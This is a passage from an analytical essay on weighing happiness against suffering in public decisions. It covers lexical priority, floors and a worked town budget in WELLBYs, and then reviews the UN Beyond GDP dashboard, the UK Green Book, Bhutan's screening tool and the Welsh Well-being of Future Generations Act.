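The lexical threshold view allows offsetting but makes an exception for the worst suffering. Ord objects to it with a long series of pains, from extreme agony down to a pinprick, in which neighbouring pains are barely distinguishable. *Against Negative Utilitarianism* gives a simple version in which somebody cools scalding water a little at a time. It is hard to believe that one person in water at one temperature would matter more than any number of people in water a tenth of a degree cooler. But if each pain is only, say, 1.1 times as bad as the next one down, after 100 steps the agony is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as bad as the pinprick, and enough pinpricks would outweigh it.

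Defenders have several replies. The Center for Reducing Suffering objects that multiplying in this way assumes what needs to be proved, namely that every pain has a size and that the sizes of many small pains add up without limit. Knutsson adds that one can hold that some suffering is worse than any number of pinpricks without calling it "infinitely" worse. Happiness might also add less and less value as its total grows. If *n* units of happiness are worth 1,000 × *n* ÷ (*n* + 1,000), their value never reaches 1,000, so no amount of happiness could outweigh an agony of −1,000, and no step in the series needs a sudden jump.

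These replies show that the threshold view is consistent, but it still has drawbacks. With the formula above, the first 1,000 units of happiness are worth 500 and the next 1,000 only about 167, so a birthday party would matter less merely because strangers elsewhere were already happy. Dropping the formula means accepting a jump somewhere in the series, even if nobody can say exactly where. The most natural place for the jump is the point at which pain becomes unbearable, but even that point isn't fixed, since a woman in labour may say at midnight that she cannot bear another minute and say at breakfast that it was worth it.

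Rejecting the threshold view has a price too, as Mogensen shows with an argument that leads to it from plausible beginnings:

1. Some number of lives of unrelieved torture would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. If so, a single tortured life must also be worse than any number of those mildly bad lives. If it were no worse than, say, a billion of them, then ten tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion, and so on up to whatever number step 1 requires.
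3. For any group of happy lives, adding enough mildly bad lives along with them makes the world worse.
4. One tortured life is worse than all those mildly bad lives, so adding it along with the happy lives also makes the world worse, however many happy lives there are.

The argument assumes that any two populations can be compared, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that unaffected people make no difference to the ranking. Dropping the first assumption helps only a little, because it would still follow that there is some *number* of tortured lives that nothing can compensate for.

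Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion. Someone who believes that harms add up across lives will reject step 1 and accept that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony. That is hard to believe, but it involves numbers so large that nobody's intuitions about them deserve much trust. The argument is mainly useful for showing that the threshold view is not eccentric, since people who find it absurd usually accept at least one of the premises that lead to it.

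### When a tiny chance decides everything

Lexical priority causes more practical trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a town gives absolute priority to preventing agony and is considering a concert that 10,000 people would enjoy. The concert adds one chance in a billion that somebody will suffer terrible burns. If the town compares expected amounts of agony first, it must cancel. It would have to cancel the school play and close the swimming pool for the same reason. Almost any two options differ slightly in their chance of causing agony, so happiness would hardly ever affect the town's choice.

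In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that such theories risk being irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. The concert illustrates the absurd demands. The town could avoid them by applying the priority only to certain harms, but then the priority would almost never apply. It could instead ignore any risk below one in 1,000. It could then approve 1,000 concerts one by one, each with a risk of one in 2,000, even though the programme as a whole would be unacceptable because the chance of somebody being burned would be about 39 per cent.

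*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that lexical theories can nevertheless give satisfactory guidance. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical priority in practice* disputes the related charge that these theories would commit all resources to a narrow range of actions. Preventing agony does take doctors, peace, education and a working economy, so the priority would allow much of ordinary life, but only for the sake of preventing agony. The town does better to set one limit on risk for the whole year's programme and choose the concerts people would most enjoy within it, although this is a floor rule and no longer lexical priority.

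Tiny probabilities also cause problems for ordinary sums. If happiness adds up without limit, a one-in-a-billion chance of creating 10²⁰ happy lives is worth 10¹¹ happy lives, more than the world's present population. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that if a theory lets a large enough payoff make up for any drop in probability, it ranks even the slightest chance of an infinite payoff above every certain finite one. Lexical priority is worse in everyday use, because sums run into this problem only when someone promises an enormous payoff, whereas every bus journey carries a small risk of agony.

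### Conditions that make suffering possible too

Preserving enabling conditions can conflict with reducing suffering even when there is enough money for both, because the same conditions also enable suffering. A stable climate lets farmers feed a city and also fill sheds with caged hens. Courts enforce the contracts of both hospices and slaughterhouses. If humanity survives, more people will love their lives and more people will be tortured.

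Suffering-focused writers draw a pessimistic conclusion from this more often than others do. Knutsson thinks that sentient beings on Earth fare terribly overall, and cites two experts who rated farm animals' lives on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged laying hens −8 and −7. Such ratings are rough, since the same experts gave chickens raised for meat 3 and −8. On the lexical threshold view the balance hardly matters, because among billions of future lives at least one will almost certainly be too bad for any good to compensate for, and it would then be better if nobody else were ever born. Mogensen points to two ways to avoid this conclusion. The threshold might be misery so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever reach it. People may also have reasons to keep humanity going that do not depend on whether adding lives makes the world better.

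On the opposing view, survival is valuable because most people are glad to be alive, their descendants could be much better off, and only survivors can put things right. If humans died out tomorrow, wild animals would go on starving and being eaten, and no one would be left to help them. Many suffering-focused writers accept some of this, and Ajantaival thinks preventing extreme suffering is a task for many cooperating generations.

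Nobody can predict whether happiness will exceed suffering over the next 10,000 years. This uncertainty favours survival to some extent, because only survivors can change course. But a worldwide tyranny could take away that ability for as long as humanity lasts. It therefore makes sense to give special protection to the conditions that let people notice and correct their mistakes, such as a free press, honest science and leaders whom voters can remove. People who fear future suffering and people who hope for future happiness both have reason to support this.

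### Surviving and flourishing as separate factors

Keeping humanity alive and making its future good are different tasks, and people who talk about "protecting the future" often mean only the first. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), from a research organisation that studies humanity's long-term prospects, separates them in a simple model:

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

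S is the probability that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless. F is the expected value of the future if it does, as a share of the best that people could feasibly achieve. With S at 80 per cent and F at 10 per cent, five percentage points have these effects:

| | S | F | S × F | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.080 | |
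| Five more points of survival | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.085 | 0.005 |
| Five more points of value | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.120 | 0.040 |

The gain from value is eight times as large. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) also compares solving each problem completely. Making survival certain would add 0.02, while making the future perfect given survival would add 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

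These results depend on the starting figures. One more point of survival adds F, and one more point of value adds S, so raising the lower factor by a point adds more. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that survival would matter more if it almost guaranteed a near-best future. With F at 90 per cent, five points of survival would add 0.045, and five points of value would still add 0.04. The 10 per cent estimate for F is a judgement that nobody can check. MacAskill once put F below 1 per cent, then raised it to nearly 10 and later settled on 5 to 10, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025).

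Percentage points of S and F may also differ greatly in how hard they are to gain, which MacAskill regards as the strongest argument against his view. Most people already want to avoid dying in a catastrophe, so a campaign against pandemics has public support. One foundation can stockpile protective equipment, while fair rules for settling space would need the agreement of many governments, including some that would lose out. Early work may also prove irrelevant once circumstances change. Forethought guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival but 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the two roughly cancel out. Its best evidence for optimism is that preventing a takeover by AI systems also looked hopeless a decade ago, before researchers and funders built up the field. A single success is weak evidence, because people seldom remember the fields that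 never made progress.

Another objection is that improvements may fade. Extinction is permanent, whereas a wise constitution can fail within a generation. If value is spread evenly over the future, the improvement worth 0.04 has to last for at least an eighth of that future to match the 0.005 from survival. For a future of a million years, that means 125,000 years, and no institution has lasted a tenth as long. MacAskill argues that lasting effects are possible, and some early decisions, such as who controls the most powerful technology, might become fixed. But anyone who expects a particular reform to last that long has to show why it would. Preventing extinction has a milder version of the same problem, since a species that survives this century could still die out in the next.

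Forethought assumes that F is positive. If the future were bad on balance, with F at −10 per cent, raising the probability of survival by five percentage points would reduce expected value by 0.005, while raising F by five points would still add 0.04. MacAskill accordingly counts preventing enormous future suffering as work on flourishing. People who disagree about whether humanity's survival is good can therefore still agree to improve its future.

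### Floors, and what to do when every option breaches one

Floors combine much of what is attractive in the other rules. They can protect people from agony, and protect irreplaceable things, without letting a minor pain such as a pinprick rule out something many people would enjoy. Above the floors, people can add up gains and losses in the ordinary way, giving suffering extra weight if they want. Floors are also easier to defend against lobbyists than exchange rates are, because a lobbyist cannot justify breaching a floor by finding a few more beneficiaries.

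The weakness of any floor is that it treats people just below it very differently from people just above it, even when their lives are almost the same. If a town promises that nobody's life satisfaction will fall below 4, a man at 3.9 has an absolute claim and a woman at 4.1 has none. Taken literally, the rule would require the town to spend its whole budget on raising his score by 0.1. Floors should therefore cover only a few serious things, such as unrelieved agony, lack of drinking water and the permanent loss of an enabling condition. They also need an exception for unreasonable costs, like the one in the safe minimum standard for species.

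When no option keeps to every floor, it is better to stay as close to the floors as possible. A rule that instead returned to the highest total would be dangerous, because an official could escape all the floors by breaching one.

Suppose that in a drought a town of 10,000 people has 475,000 litres of water a day, and that the leaking main to a hillside district of 500 people loses 75,000 of them. The town has promised everyone 50 litres a day and has also promised not to pump its aquifer below a safe level. It has three options until the rains come:

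- Ration everyone to 40 litres.
- Shut the leaking main, so that the hillside gets nothing and everyone else gets 50 litres.
- Pump below the safe level, which gives everyone 50 litres but might ruin the aquifer for good.

Pumping should be the last resort, because rationing ends when it rains and a ruined aquifer may never recover. Going without any water is far more than five times as bad as going without 10 litres in 50, so a comparison of rationing with shutting the main should give extra weight to severe shortfalls. Squaring each person's shortfall before adding is one simple way to do this. Rationing then scores 10,000 × 10² = 1,000,000 and shutting the main scores 500 × 50² = 1,250,000, so rationing is the smaller breach. Counting the people left short would instead favour shutting the main, which affects 500 people rather than 10,000. Adding up the missing litres would also favour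 it, because they come to 25,000 a day against 100,000 under rationing.

The town should ration, set a date for reviewing the decision and start repairing the main. If 40 litres were too little to live on, or if the hillside residents could fetch water from a tanker, the answer might change. The promise of 50 litres still stands during rationing, so the town owes its residents the missing 10 litres and has to keep looking for a way to supply them.

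## One decision worked through with numbers

The town in the drought had only one kind of harm to compare. The next case, also invented, brings all three requirements into one budget. A town of 80,000 people has £50 million and three proposals, each of which would use all of it. Intensive therapy would raise the life satisfaction of the 4,000 residents with severe depression or anxiety by 1 point. New parks would raise it by 0.1 points for 60,000 people. New wells would end frequent water cuts for 50,000 people and raise their satisfaction by 0.15 points, but would draw the aquifer down faster than rain refills it. The council counts two years of benefits and adds them up in WELLBYs (one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year):

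| | Calculation | WELLBYs | Days of severe suffering averted | Aquifer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 4,000 × 1 × 2 | 8,000 | 240,000 | No effect |
| Parks | 60,000 × 0.1 × 2 | 12,000 | 0 | No effect |
| Wells | 50,000 × 0.15 × 2 | 15,000 | 0 | Falls every year |

At £13,000 per WELLBY, the benefits come to £104 million, £156 million and £195 million. All three projects look worth their cost, so the council has to decide which one to fund first.

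### The ranking under each rule

| Rule | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Sum | Wells, parks, therapy |
| Floor on the aquifer, then the sum | Parks, therapy |
| Floor on the aquifer, then lexical priority for severe suffering | Therapy, parks |

The floor here is that yearly pumping may not exceed yearly refill. It excludes these wells however many people they help, but a smaller scheme that stayed within the refill would pass. That scheme would beat the parks if it kept more than four fifths of the benefit.

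Under lexical priority, a single averted day of severe suffering can decide the ranking, so the zeros in the first table matter as much as the 240,000. If each of the 60,000 park users avoided slightly more than four such days over the two years, the parks would avert more severe suffering than therapy and rank first. That is unlikely for a typical user, but a zero in a proposal often means only that nobody checked for an effect.

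The remaining rule, a sum with extra weight for suffering, gives no ranking until somebody chooses the weight.

### How far each number can move

A switching value is the value of an uncertain input at which the preferred option changes. If each day of severe suffering counts for *x* WELLBYs beyond what life satisfaction already records, therapy overtakes the parks when

8,000 + 240,000*x* > 12,000

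so *x* must exceed 1/60. One sixtieth of a WELLBY is about 6 points of life satisfaction for one day. A council could reasonably believe that a survey about life as a whole misses that much.

For therapy to overtake the wells without the floor, *x* must exceed 7,000 ÷ 240,000, or about 10.6 points for the day. That is more than the whole scale, so a missed drop in satisfaction cannot make up the difference. Anyone who prefers therapy to the wells on these figures must give suffering extra moral weight, think the scale cannot capture how bad those days are, or worry about the aquifer.

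The risk to the aquifer also has a switching value. If the aquifer's failure would mean a loss of 500,000 WELLBYs (for example, 50,000 people each losing one point for ten years), the wells lose their lead of 3,000 over the parks once they raise the chance of failure by 0.6 percentage points (3,000 ÷ 500,000). Above 1.4 percentage points the wells also fall behind therapy, and above 3 they do more harm than good. If the failure came 30 years from now and the council discounted it at 1.5 per cent a year, the first threshold would rise to about 0.94 percentage points.

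No hydrologist can reliably tell a risk of 0.3 per cent from one of 1 per cent, which is a good reason to have a floor. An aquifer that loses more water than it gains will eventually run dry unless the pumping stops. The risk therefore depends largely on whether a future council would turn off wells that 50,000 people had come to rely on. Counting 20 years of benefits would increase the wells' lead over the parks to 30,000 WELLBYs and the threshold to 6 per cent, but 20 years of overpumping could easily add more risk than that.

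The estimates of life satisfaction have switching values as well. These use the plain sum, without the floor:

| Input | Estimate | What changes the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the wells | 0.15 points | Below 0.12, the parks beat the wells |
| Gain from the parks | 0.10 points | Above 0.125, the parks beat the wells; below 0.067, therapy beats the parks |
| Gain from therapy | 1.0 point | Above 1.5, therapy beats the parks; above 1.875, it beats the wells |
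| Duration of the parks' benefit | 2 years | Above 2.5 years, the parks beat the wells |

Each row changes only one input, which makes the ranking look sturdier than it is. If the parks add 0.08 points instead of 0.1 and therapy adds 1.2 instead of 1, the two projects tie at 9,600 WELLBYs, even though neither figure reaches its own switching value. The council should also test combinations of errors, especially those likely to occur together.

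### Counting relief once

The 240,000 days are not a separate benefit from therapy's 8,000 WELLBYs, because patients become more satisfied with their lives partly by having fewer terrible days.

Suppose a day of severe suffering is 7 points worse than an ordinary day, the gap the Treasury puts between full health and a state as bad as being dead. The averted days are then worth 240,000 × 7 ÷ 365, or about 4,600 WELLBYs. If an analyst adds all of this to the 8,000, therapy's total rises to 12,600 and overtakes the parks. If she also adds a gain of 0.14 QALYs per patient, at 7 WELLBYs per QALY, the total rises by another 3,900 or so to about 16,500 and overtakes the wells too. Therapy has moved from last place to first because she has counted much of the same relief three times.

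The council can find out how much of the relief is already included in life satisfaction. Sixty days at 7 points, spread over two years, average 0.58 points. Researchers could compare patients whose ordinary days are alike but who differ by 60 severe days. If those with the extra 60 rate their lives 0.58 points lower, the survey misses nothing and the analyst should add nothing. If the gap is only 0.29 points, the survey misses half, and she may add 2,300 WELLBYs. Therapy would then total 10,300, still behind the parks.

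HM Treasury accepts QALYs as a cross-check on a wellbeing estimate but treats adding the two as double counting. It also warns against counting later effects twice. If volunteering helps a young man find a job, an analyst who counts the wellbeing he gets from the job should not also count a lasting benefit from the volunteering. The same applies to therapy patients who return to work, because their life satisfaction ratings already reflect the job and what the wages buy.

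If the council also gives suffering extra weight on moral grounds, it should record that separately from any correction for what the survey misses.

### How realistic the inputs are

A gain of 1 point from therapy is plausible at first, but it may not last two years. Dayson, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Using WELLBYs to demonstrate the social value of social prescribing*, studied 536 people in England who took up gardening, walking and other outdoor activities, mostly for their mental health. Their life satisfaction rose by an average of 1.7 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.7 to 2.6. But most follow-ups took place only six to twelve weeks after referral, and the study had no comparison group. People often seek help when they feel worst, so some would have improved anyway.

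Randomised trials give smaller figures. They mostly test collaborative care, in which a case manager works with the patient's doctor and other professionals and changes the treatment if it isn't helping. In *Long-term clinical and cost-effectiveness of collaborative care (versus usual care)*, English patients with depression and either diabetes or heart disease gained 0.14 QALYs over two years. At 7 WELLBYs per QALY, that is about 1 WELLBY each, half what the council assumed. *Cost-Effectiveness of Collaborative Care for Depression in UK Primary Care* reports a gain of 0.02 QALYs over one year, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

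Sixty averted days per patient is within the range of the evidence, though the match is loose. *Cost-Effectiveness of Collaborative Care for the Treatment of Depressive Disorders* (Grochtdreis, Brettschneider and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 19 economic evaluations. In those that followed patients for two years, collaborative care added 48 to 107 depression-free days. On many of those days, patients would otherwise have been mildly depressed rather than in agony. *Primary care and community interventions for multimorbidity involving depression or anxiety* finds that the effect of collaborative care on symptoms lasts 18 to 24 months, but has no data on psychotherapy for that period.

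The council's figure for the parks is probably too high. *Would you be happier living in a greener urban area?* (2013) used survey data that followed more than 10,000 people over time, which made it possible to control for lasting differences between them, such as personality. According to the University of Exeter's *Greener urban areas are linked to higher life satisfaction*, living in a relatively green area had about a tenth of the effect of having a job. If unemployment lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points, the effect of living in a greener area is about 0.05 points, half the council's figure of 0.1.

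*The Economic Value of Health Benefits Associated with Urban Park Investment* predicts a gain of 0.0084 points on a 1 to 5 scale, or about 0.02 on the 0 to 10 scale, for people near a small proposed park of about 1.2 acres. By the same method, a gain of 0.1 would take roughly 6.5 new acres near every resident, assuming that each acre does as much good as the first. A gain of 0.02 to 0.05 would give 2,400 to 6,000 WELLBYs over two years. *What Is There to Gain?* describes a British greenway scheme after which mental wellbeing did not change. The benefits of parks may, however, last longer than the council assumed. *Long-term impacts of co-designed sustainable park improvements on physical activity* found that people were still walking more at least five years later, although this does not show that they were more satisfied with life.

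The evidence is weakest for the wells. The nearest figures in HM Treasury's guidance are for sewage inside the home, which lowers life satisfaction by about 0.5 points for six months, and for living near a smelly sewage works, which lowers it by about 0.05. A gain of 0.15 is believable for households whose taps run dry every week, but not for those that lose their water twice a year. Because the wells no longer rank first if the gain is below 0.12, the council should survey the affected streets before relying on the 0.15 figure.

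The least realistic input is the price of therapy, which the council's proposal puts at £12,500 per patient. *The economic case for mental healthcare* (Layard, 2023) puts the cost of the National Health Service's talking therapies at about £1,000 per patient, for an average of eight sessions. The English trial that found a gain of 0.14 QALYs reports a cost of £13,069 per QALY, which implies about £1,800 per patient. People with severe illness may need more expensive therapy, but the council should explain why it would cost seven times the trial's figure.

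If £2,000 per patient is enough, therapy for all 4,000 people costs £8 million, and the council no longer has to choose only one project. The other £42 million pays for 84 per cent of the parks programme. On the council's original estimates, this combination produces 8,000 + 10,080 = 18,080 WELLBYs, more than the wells. It also leaves the aquifer alone and averts all 240,000 days of severe suffering, so it ranks first under every rule, and the council can choose it without agreeing on how much weight to give suffering. On the lower estimates from the research, it produces between 6,000 and 9,000 WELLBYs, compared with 2,400 to 6,000 for the whole parks programme alone.

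### The decision record

A short record lets people who were not in the room repeat the calculation and find the step they disagree with. It should include the rejected options, the figures that the council left out and the strongest objection. HM Treasury recommends a summary table partly so that decision makers don't compare options by their benefit-cost ratios alone. The town's version, with an invented objection, could fit on one page:

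| Entry | What the council records |
|---|---|
| Decision | Spend £8m on therapy for 4,000 residents and £42m on parks. Reject the present design for the wells. |
| Who counts | All residents equally. The floor also protects farms outside the town that use the aquifer. |
| Floor | Yearly pumping may not exceed yearly refill. |
| Rule above the floor | Highest total of WELLBYs. Extra weight for suffering would not change the choice. |
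| Original estimates, two years | Therapy 8,000; parks 12,000; wells 15,000. |
| Estimates after checking | Therapy 4,000; all the parks 2,400 to 6,000; therapy plus 84 per cent of the parks 6,000 to 9,000. No direct evidence on the wells. |
| Reported but not added | 240,000 days of severe suffering, less any that the trials do not support; QALYs, as a cross-check only. |
| Weakest assumptions | That £2,000 buys effective treatment for severe illness; that the parks' benefits are in proportion to spending. |
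| What would reverse the decision | A therapy price above about £8,300 per patient, which would make the parks alone better on their highest checked estimate; a wells design that stays within the refill and produces more WELLBYs than this plan. |
| Main objection | Two councillors voted for the wells because 50,000 people have unreliable water now and the parks can wait. |
| Checks after one year | Life satisfaction and severe days among patients, compared with people still waiting for treatment, with places on the waiting list drawn by lot; life satisfaction near the new parks and in similar streets without them; the level of the aquifer every month. |
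| Where to find the workings | Published spreadsheet, with a source and a named author for every figure. |

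## How governments have turned the axiom into procedures

Nothing obliges the town's next council to keep a decision record. A government that wants promotion, reduction and preservation to influence its decisions year after year needs a procedure that outlasts the people who designed it. Four designs differ in what they measure, who decides and what happens when something falls short:

| | What officials measure | Who decides | What happens on failure |
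|---|---|---|---|
| UN dashboard | 31 national indicators | Each government | Nothing automatic |
| UK Green Book | Costs and benefits of each option, in money where possible | Ministers, on officials' advice | Officials drop options that miss the objectives |
| Bhutan's screening tool | Expected effects on 26 aspects of happiness | Two scoring panels, then the government | The policy should go no further |
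| Welsh Act | Progress towards seven goals | Each public body | Published criticism |

### The UN dashboard

In 2024 the UN's member states asked for a short list of indicators to complement GDP. In May 2026 the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposed 31 indicators in *Counting What Counts* (2026). They fall into four components: five for foundational principles (peace, human rights and respect for the planet), 14 for current well-being, six for equity and inclusion, and six for sustainability and resilience. Many countries already collect nearly half of the indicators because these come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

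These components do not match the axiom's three requirements. Sorting the indicators by the requirement that each serves best gives roughly this division:

| Requirement | Number | What the indicators cover |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 11 | Income, underused labour, unpaid care, healthy life expectancy, birth weight, school results, digital skills, life satisfaction, public services, clean air, safe water |
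| Reduction | 8 | Deaths in conflict, murder, violence by partners, discrimination, safety after dark, loneliness, poverty, overlapping deprivations |
| Preservation | 8 | Greenhouse gases, biodiversity, buildings and machines, natural assets, trust in other people, confidence in the civil service, young people outside work and education, years lost to early death |
| None directly (fair shares) | 4 | Wealth of the richest 1 per cent, income inequality, women's pay, rural roads |

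Only one of the 31 indicators, the share of people who said they were lonely for much of the previous day, directly measures a painful feeling. The questions about discrimination and feeling safe after dark come close. The other indicators in the second row count events and circumstances that usually cause suffering. None of the 31 covers physical pain, depression, anxiety or the suffering of animals.

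The group acknowledges that its figures do not fully capture mental health, and it asks statisticians to develop better ones. It also thinks that no metric can meaningfully measure torture or forced disappearances, and that these need other kinds of monitoring. This is sensible, because a government should not be able to present a small number of torture victims as good progress. But statisticians can survey people about ordinary pain as easily as about loneliness.

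For preservation, the group tracks natural capital separately to avoid what it calls a "sustainability mirage". When a country adds up all its assets, new buildings and schools can hide the loss of forests and soil. The group's second reason, that the environment has intrinsic value, goes beyond the axiom.

Separate figures still do not show how much loss is too much, because the group has not established how much of each kind of capital a country needs to sustain well-being, and leaves that to later work. Some of its indicators are also weak proxies. For example, confidence in the civil service represents all of a country's institutions, but it could stay high while judges lost their independence.

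Research, innovation and the capacity of the state do not appear on the dashboard, although the group calls such "enablers" prerequisites for progress. The group included only outcomes, such as longer healthy lives, because they are easier to interpret than a larger research budget, which may or may not be good news. The drawback is delay, since a government could close its public health laboratories this year and see no effect on the dashboard until the next epidemic.

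The group's members could not agree on a headline index to publish beside GDP. A single number would be easier to publicise, but someone has to choose the weights. One candidate starts with household income per head and adjusts it for inequality. Suppose country A has an income of $20,000 and a Gini index of 0.50 (0 means that everyone has the same income, and 1 that one person has all of it). Country B has $16,000 and 0.30, and the reference level is 0.36. One simple adjustment multiplies income by (1 − Gini) ÷ (1 − 0.36):

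- A: 20,000 × 0.50 ÷ 0.64 = 15,625
- B: 16,000 × 0.70 ÷ 0.64 = 17,500

Country B ranks higher. With a milder adjustment, the square root of the same factor, A leads by about 17,700 to 16,700. The facts about the two countries are the same, so the ranking depends on how much weight we give inequality. A second candidate would also lower a country's score for poor health, dirty air and other failings. Each would need a weight, and researchers have not yet estimated most of these weights from people's preferences.

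Governments are divided on the same point. The United Nations (2026) reports that some want no headline number, some want a few and others want one composite index. Talks resumed on 10 November 2026 under Spain and Malaysia, and should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Mexico has already mapped 21 of the 31 indicators. The expert group wants every government to set up its own version by 2027, but it proposes no penalty for bad results. The figures for several indicators are typically two to four years old, so the minister responsible may have left office by the time the results appear.

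### The UK Green Book

The UN dashboard describes whole countries, while Britain's Green Book helps officials choose between particular options, such as a bypass and a bus lane. In the edition of February 2026, HM Treasury sets out four steps:

1. Officials explain why the government needs to act and set specific objectives.
2. They draw up a long list of options and drop any that would not meet the objectives.
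3. They estimate the costs, benefits and risks of about five remaining options, in money where they can. One of the five is always to carry on as before.
4. They recommend the option that offers the best value for money, and ministers or other decision makers choose.

The second step works like a floor, but the people who set the objectives choose what it protects. If a refurbishment has to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 25 per cent, for example, officials must drop a design that cuts them by 20 per cent, whatever its other merits. If emissions count only as a cost at the third step, a large enough benefit can outweigh them.

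Officials count effects on UK residents, which leaves out visitors and people who might move to the country later. For overseas aid, they also count costs and benefits to the recipient country. HM Treasury tells officials to consider the welfare of wild and domesticated animals, but does not explain how to weigh it against benefits to people.

The time limits may matter even more for preservation. Officials normally count 60 years of effects for infrastructure but only ten for regulations. Suppose a rule against overpumping would save an aquifer that would otherwise fail in 30 years. A ten-year appraisal would count ten years of costs but miss the main benefit. Officials can agree a longer period with HM Treasury, but they have to request it.

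HM Treasury has also ruled out cut-offs based on benefit-cost ratios, such as rejecting every proposal whose benefits are less than twice its costs. One reason is that the ratio leaves out effects that nobody can price. A scheme that costs £100 million and has priced benefits of £90 million is still worth doing if its unpriced benefits are worth more than £10 million. Officials can calculate this gap and explain whether the unpriced benefits could plausibly exceed it.

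The ratio also depends on whether harm is counted as a cost or subtracted from the benefits. Suppose a road brings benefits of £100 million, costs £50 million to build and causes £20 million of damage through emissions. Counting the damage as a cost gives a ratio of 100 ÷ 70 = 1.43. Subtracting it from the benefits gives 80 ÷ 50 = 1.6. The net benefit is £30 million either way, but only the second ratio would pass a cut-off of 1.5.

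Officials also may not use the ratios to compare proposals with different objectives. Ministers and councillors therefore have to use their own judgement for some of the hardest choices, such as the one between therapy, parks and wells.

Without cut-offs, a minister can defend almost any favourite project by citing benefits that nobody has priced. HM Treasury asks for rigorous scrutiny of proposals with low benefit-cost ratios, and the government now publishes the business cases for major projects. Publication is probably the better protection, because it lets people who don't work for the minister check the argument.

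### Bhutan's screening tool

Bhutan's governments have long pursued what they call Gross National Happiness, which rests on good governance, sustainable development, culture and the environment. To apply it to new policies, the Gross National Happiness Commission, then the central planning agency, had panels score each draft on a list of criteria. On stress, for example, the possible scores were:

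- 1 if the policy would increase stress
- 2 if the effect was unknown
- 3 if there would be no appreciable effect
- 4 if the policy would reduce stress

The Gross National Happiness Commission used 26 criteria, with a neutral score of 3 on each. To pass, a policy had to score above the neutral total of 78, out of a possible 104. Anyone who gave a policy a 1 or a 2 on a criterion had to identify ways to limit the harm. The proposing ministry and the Commission each ran the exercise, ideally with a varied group of at least 10 to 15 people. The Commission's *Protocol for Policy Formulation* kept the two exercises separate, so a ministry could not simply approve its own work.

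The tool is quick, and it makes officials consider effects outside their own field. An energy ministry, for example, would not normally ask how a dam affects people's stress. Scoring an unknown effect below neutral also gives the ministry a reason to investigate it.

The pass mark is much weaker than it looks, because high scores on other criteria can offset any low score. A policy could score 1 on eight criteria, 3 on one and 4 on the other 17, and still pass with 79. The scale also ignores the size of an effect, so a policy that slightly reduces stress earns the same 4 as one that nearly eliminates it, and a policy that ruins an aquifer loses no more points than one that muddies a pond.

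This happened in a milder form with a renewable energy policy, which passed with 86.46 points from the ministry and 83.40 from the Gross National Happiness Commission. Yet the Commission noted that both panels had scored it below neutral on equity, corruption, gender equality, stress and equality before the courts. In the ministry's own scoring, seven of the 26 averages were below 3. The Commission concluded that these areas needed improvement, but the low scores did not stop the policy.

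The Centre for Bhutan Studies' *GNH Screening Tool* allows some criteria to receive different treatment in the scoring if necessary, although in principle it considers all of them equally important. A good use of that exception would be to send back any policy that scores below 3 on a few essentials, whatever its total. (A later version of the tool has 22 criteria, which would put neutral at 66 out of 88.)

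### The Welsh Act

Wales put its version into law with the Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015, which covers public bodies such as councils, health boards and fire services. *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, sets out their duties. They must maximise their contribution to seven goals: a prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible Wales, with cohesive communities and a vibrant culture and thriving Welsh language. They must also meet present needs without compromising those of future generations, which is close to the Brundtland commission's wording. In doing so, they have to think long-term, prevent problems, involve the public, collaborate, and consider how their objectives affect one another.

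Each public body sets its own objectives and reports on them. The Welsh Government has national indicators, but public bodies don't have to use them to judge their progress. Derek Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner, told the committee that this piecemeal approach makes it impossible to assess progress towards the objectives.

The Auditor General examines how public bodies set their objectives and the steps they take to meet them. Walker's office advises public bodies and can formally review their work, but it cannot overturn their decisions. It has about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector of almost £30 billion, or roughly 5p for every £1,000. An accounting rule also stops it from carrying money over to pay for reviews.

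Court challenges have done no better. In 2019 a claimant challenged Neath Port Talbot council's decision to close Cymer Afan school. According to the BBC's *Law to protect future generations in Wales 'useless'*, the judge described the Act's main duty as "deliberately vague, general and aspirational" and said that judicial review was not the way to enforce it. The winning barrister's chambers, 11KBW (2019), reports that the court also found the council had complied with the Act. Powys County Council's *Llanfihangel Rhydithon C.P. School and Judicial Review* (2022) describes a similar result for another school closure. Neither claimant got permission for a full hearing.

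These rulings may not prevent every challenge. The legal academic Caer Smyth told the committee that courts might enforce some of the Act's narrower duties, such as taking account of the five ways of working. But those duties concern procedure, so a judge could consider whether a council had thought about the long term before closing a school, but not whether closing it was a good idea.

Part of the difficulty is that the goals are vague. Mick Antoniw, who helped scrutinize the bill early on, recalled in the Caerphilly Observer that it began as a sustainability bill, but nobody could define sustainability. Sidgwick found the same problem in the maxims of common-sense morality.

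### Whether the procedures changed decisions

To show that a procedure changed a decision, researchers need to know what officials would have done without it. None of these procedures was designed with a comparison group, so most of the evidence consists of audits, testimony and a few individual cases.

The best evidence comes from Wales, and it is mixed. In 2025 the Auditor General found that the Act was changing conversations, influencing longer-term planning and affecting some day-to-day decisions. He also found that some public bodies had given it little or no explicit thought, and concluded that it was not driving change across the whole system. He singled out the health service as one area that still needed to improve. Walker told the committee that Wales was not on track to achieve the seven goals, though public bodies were getting better at applying the Act.

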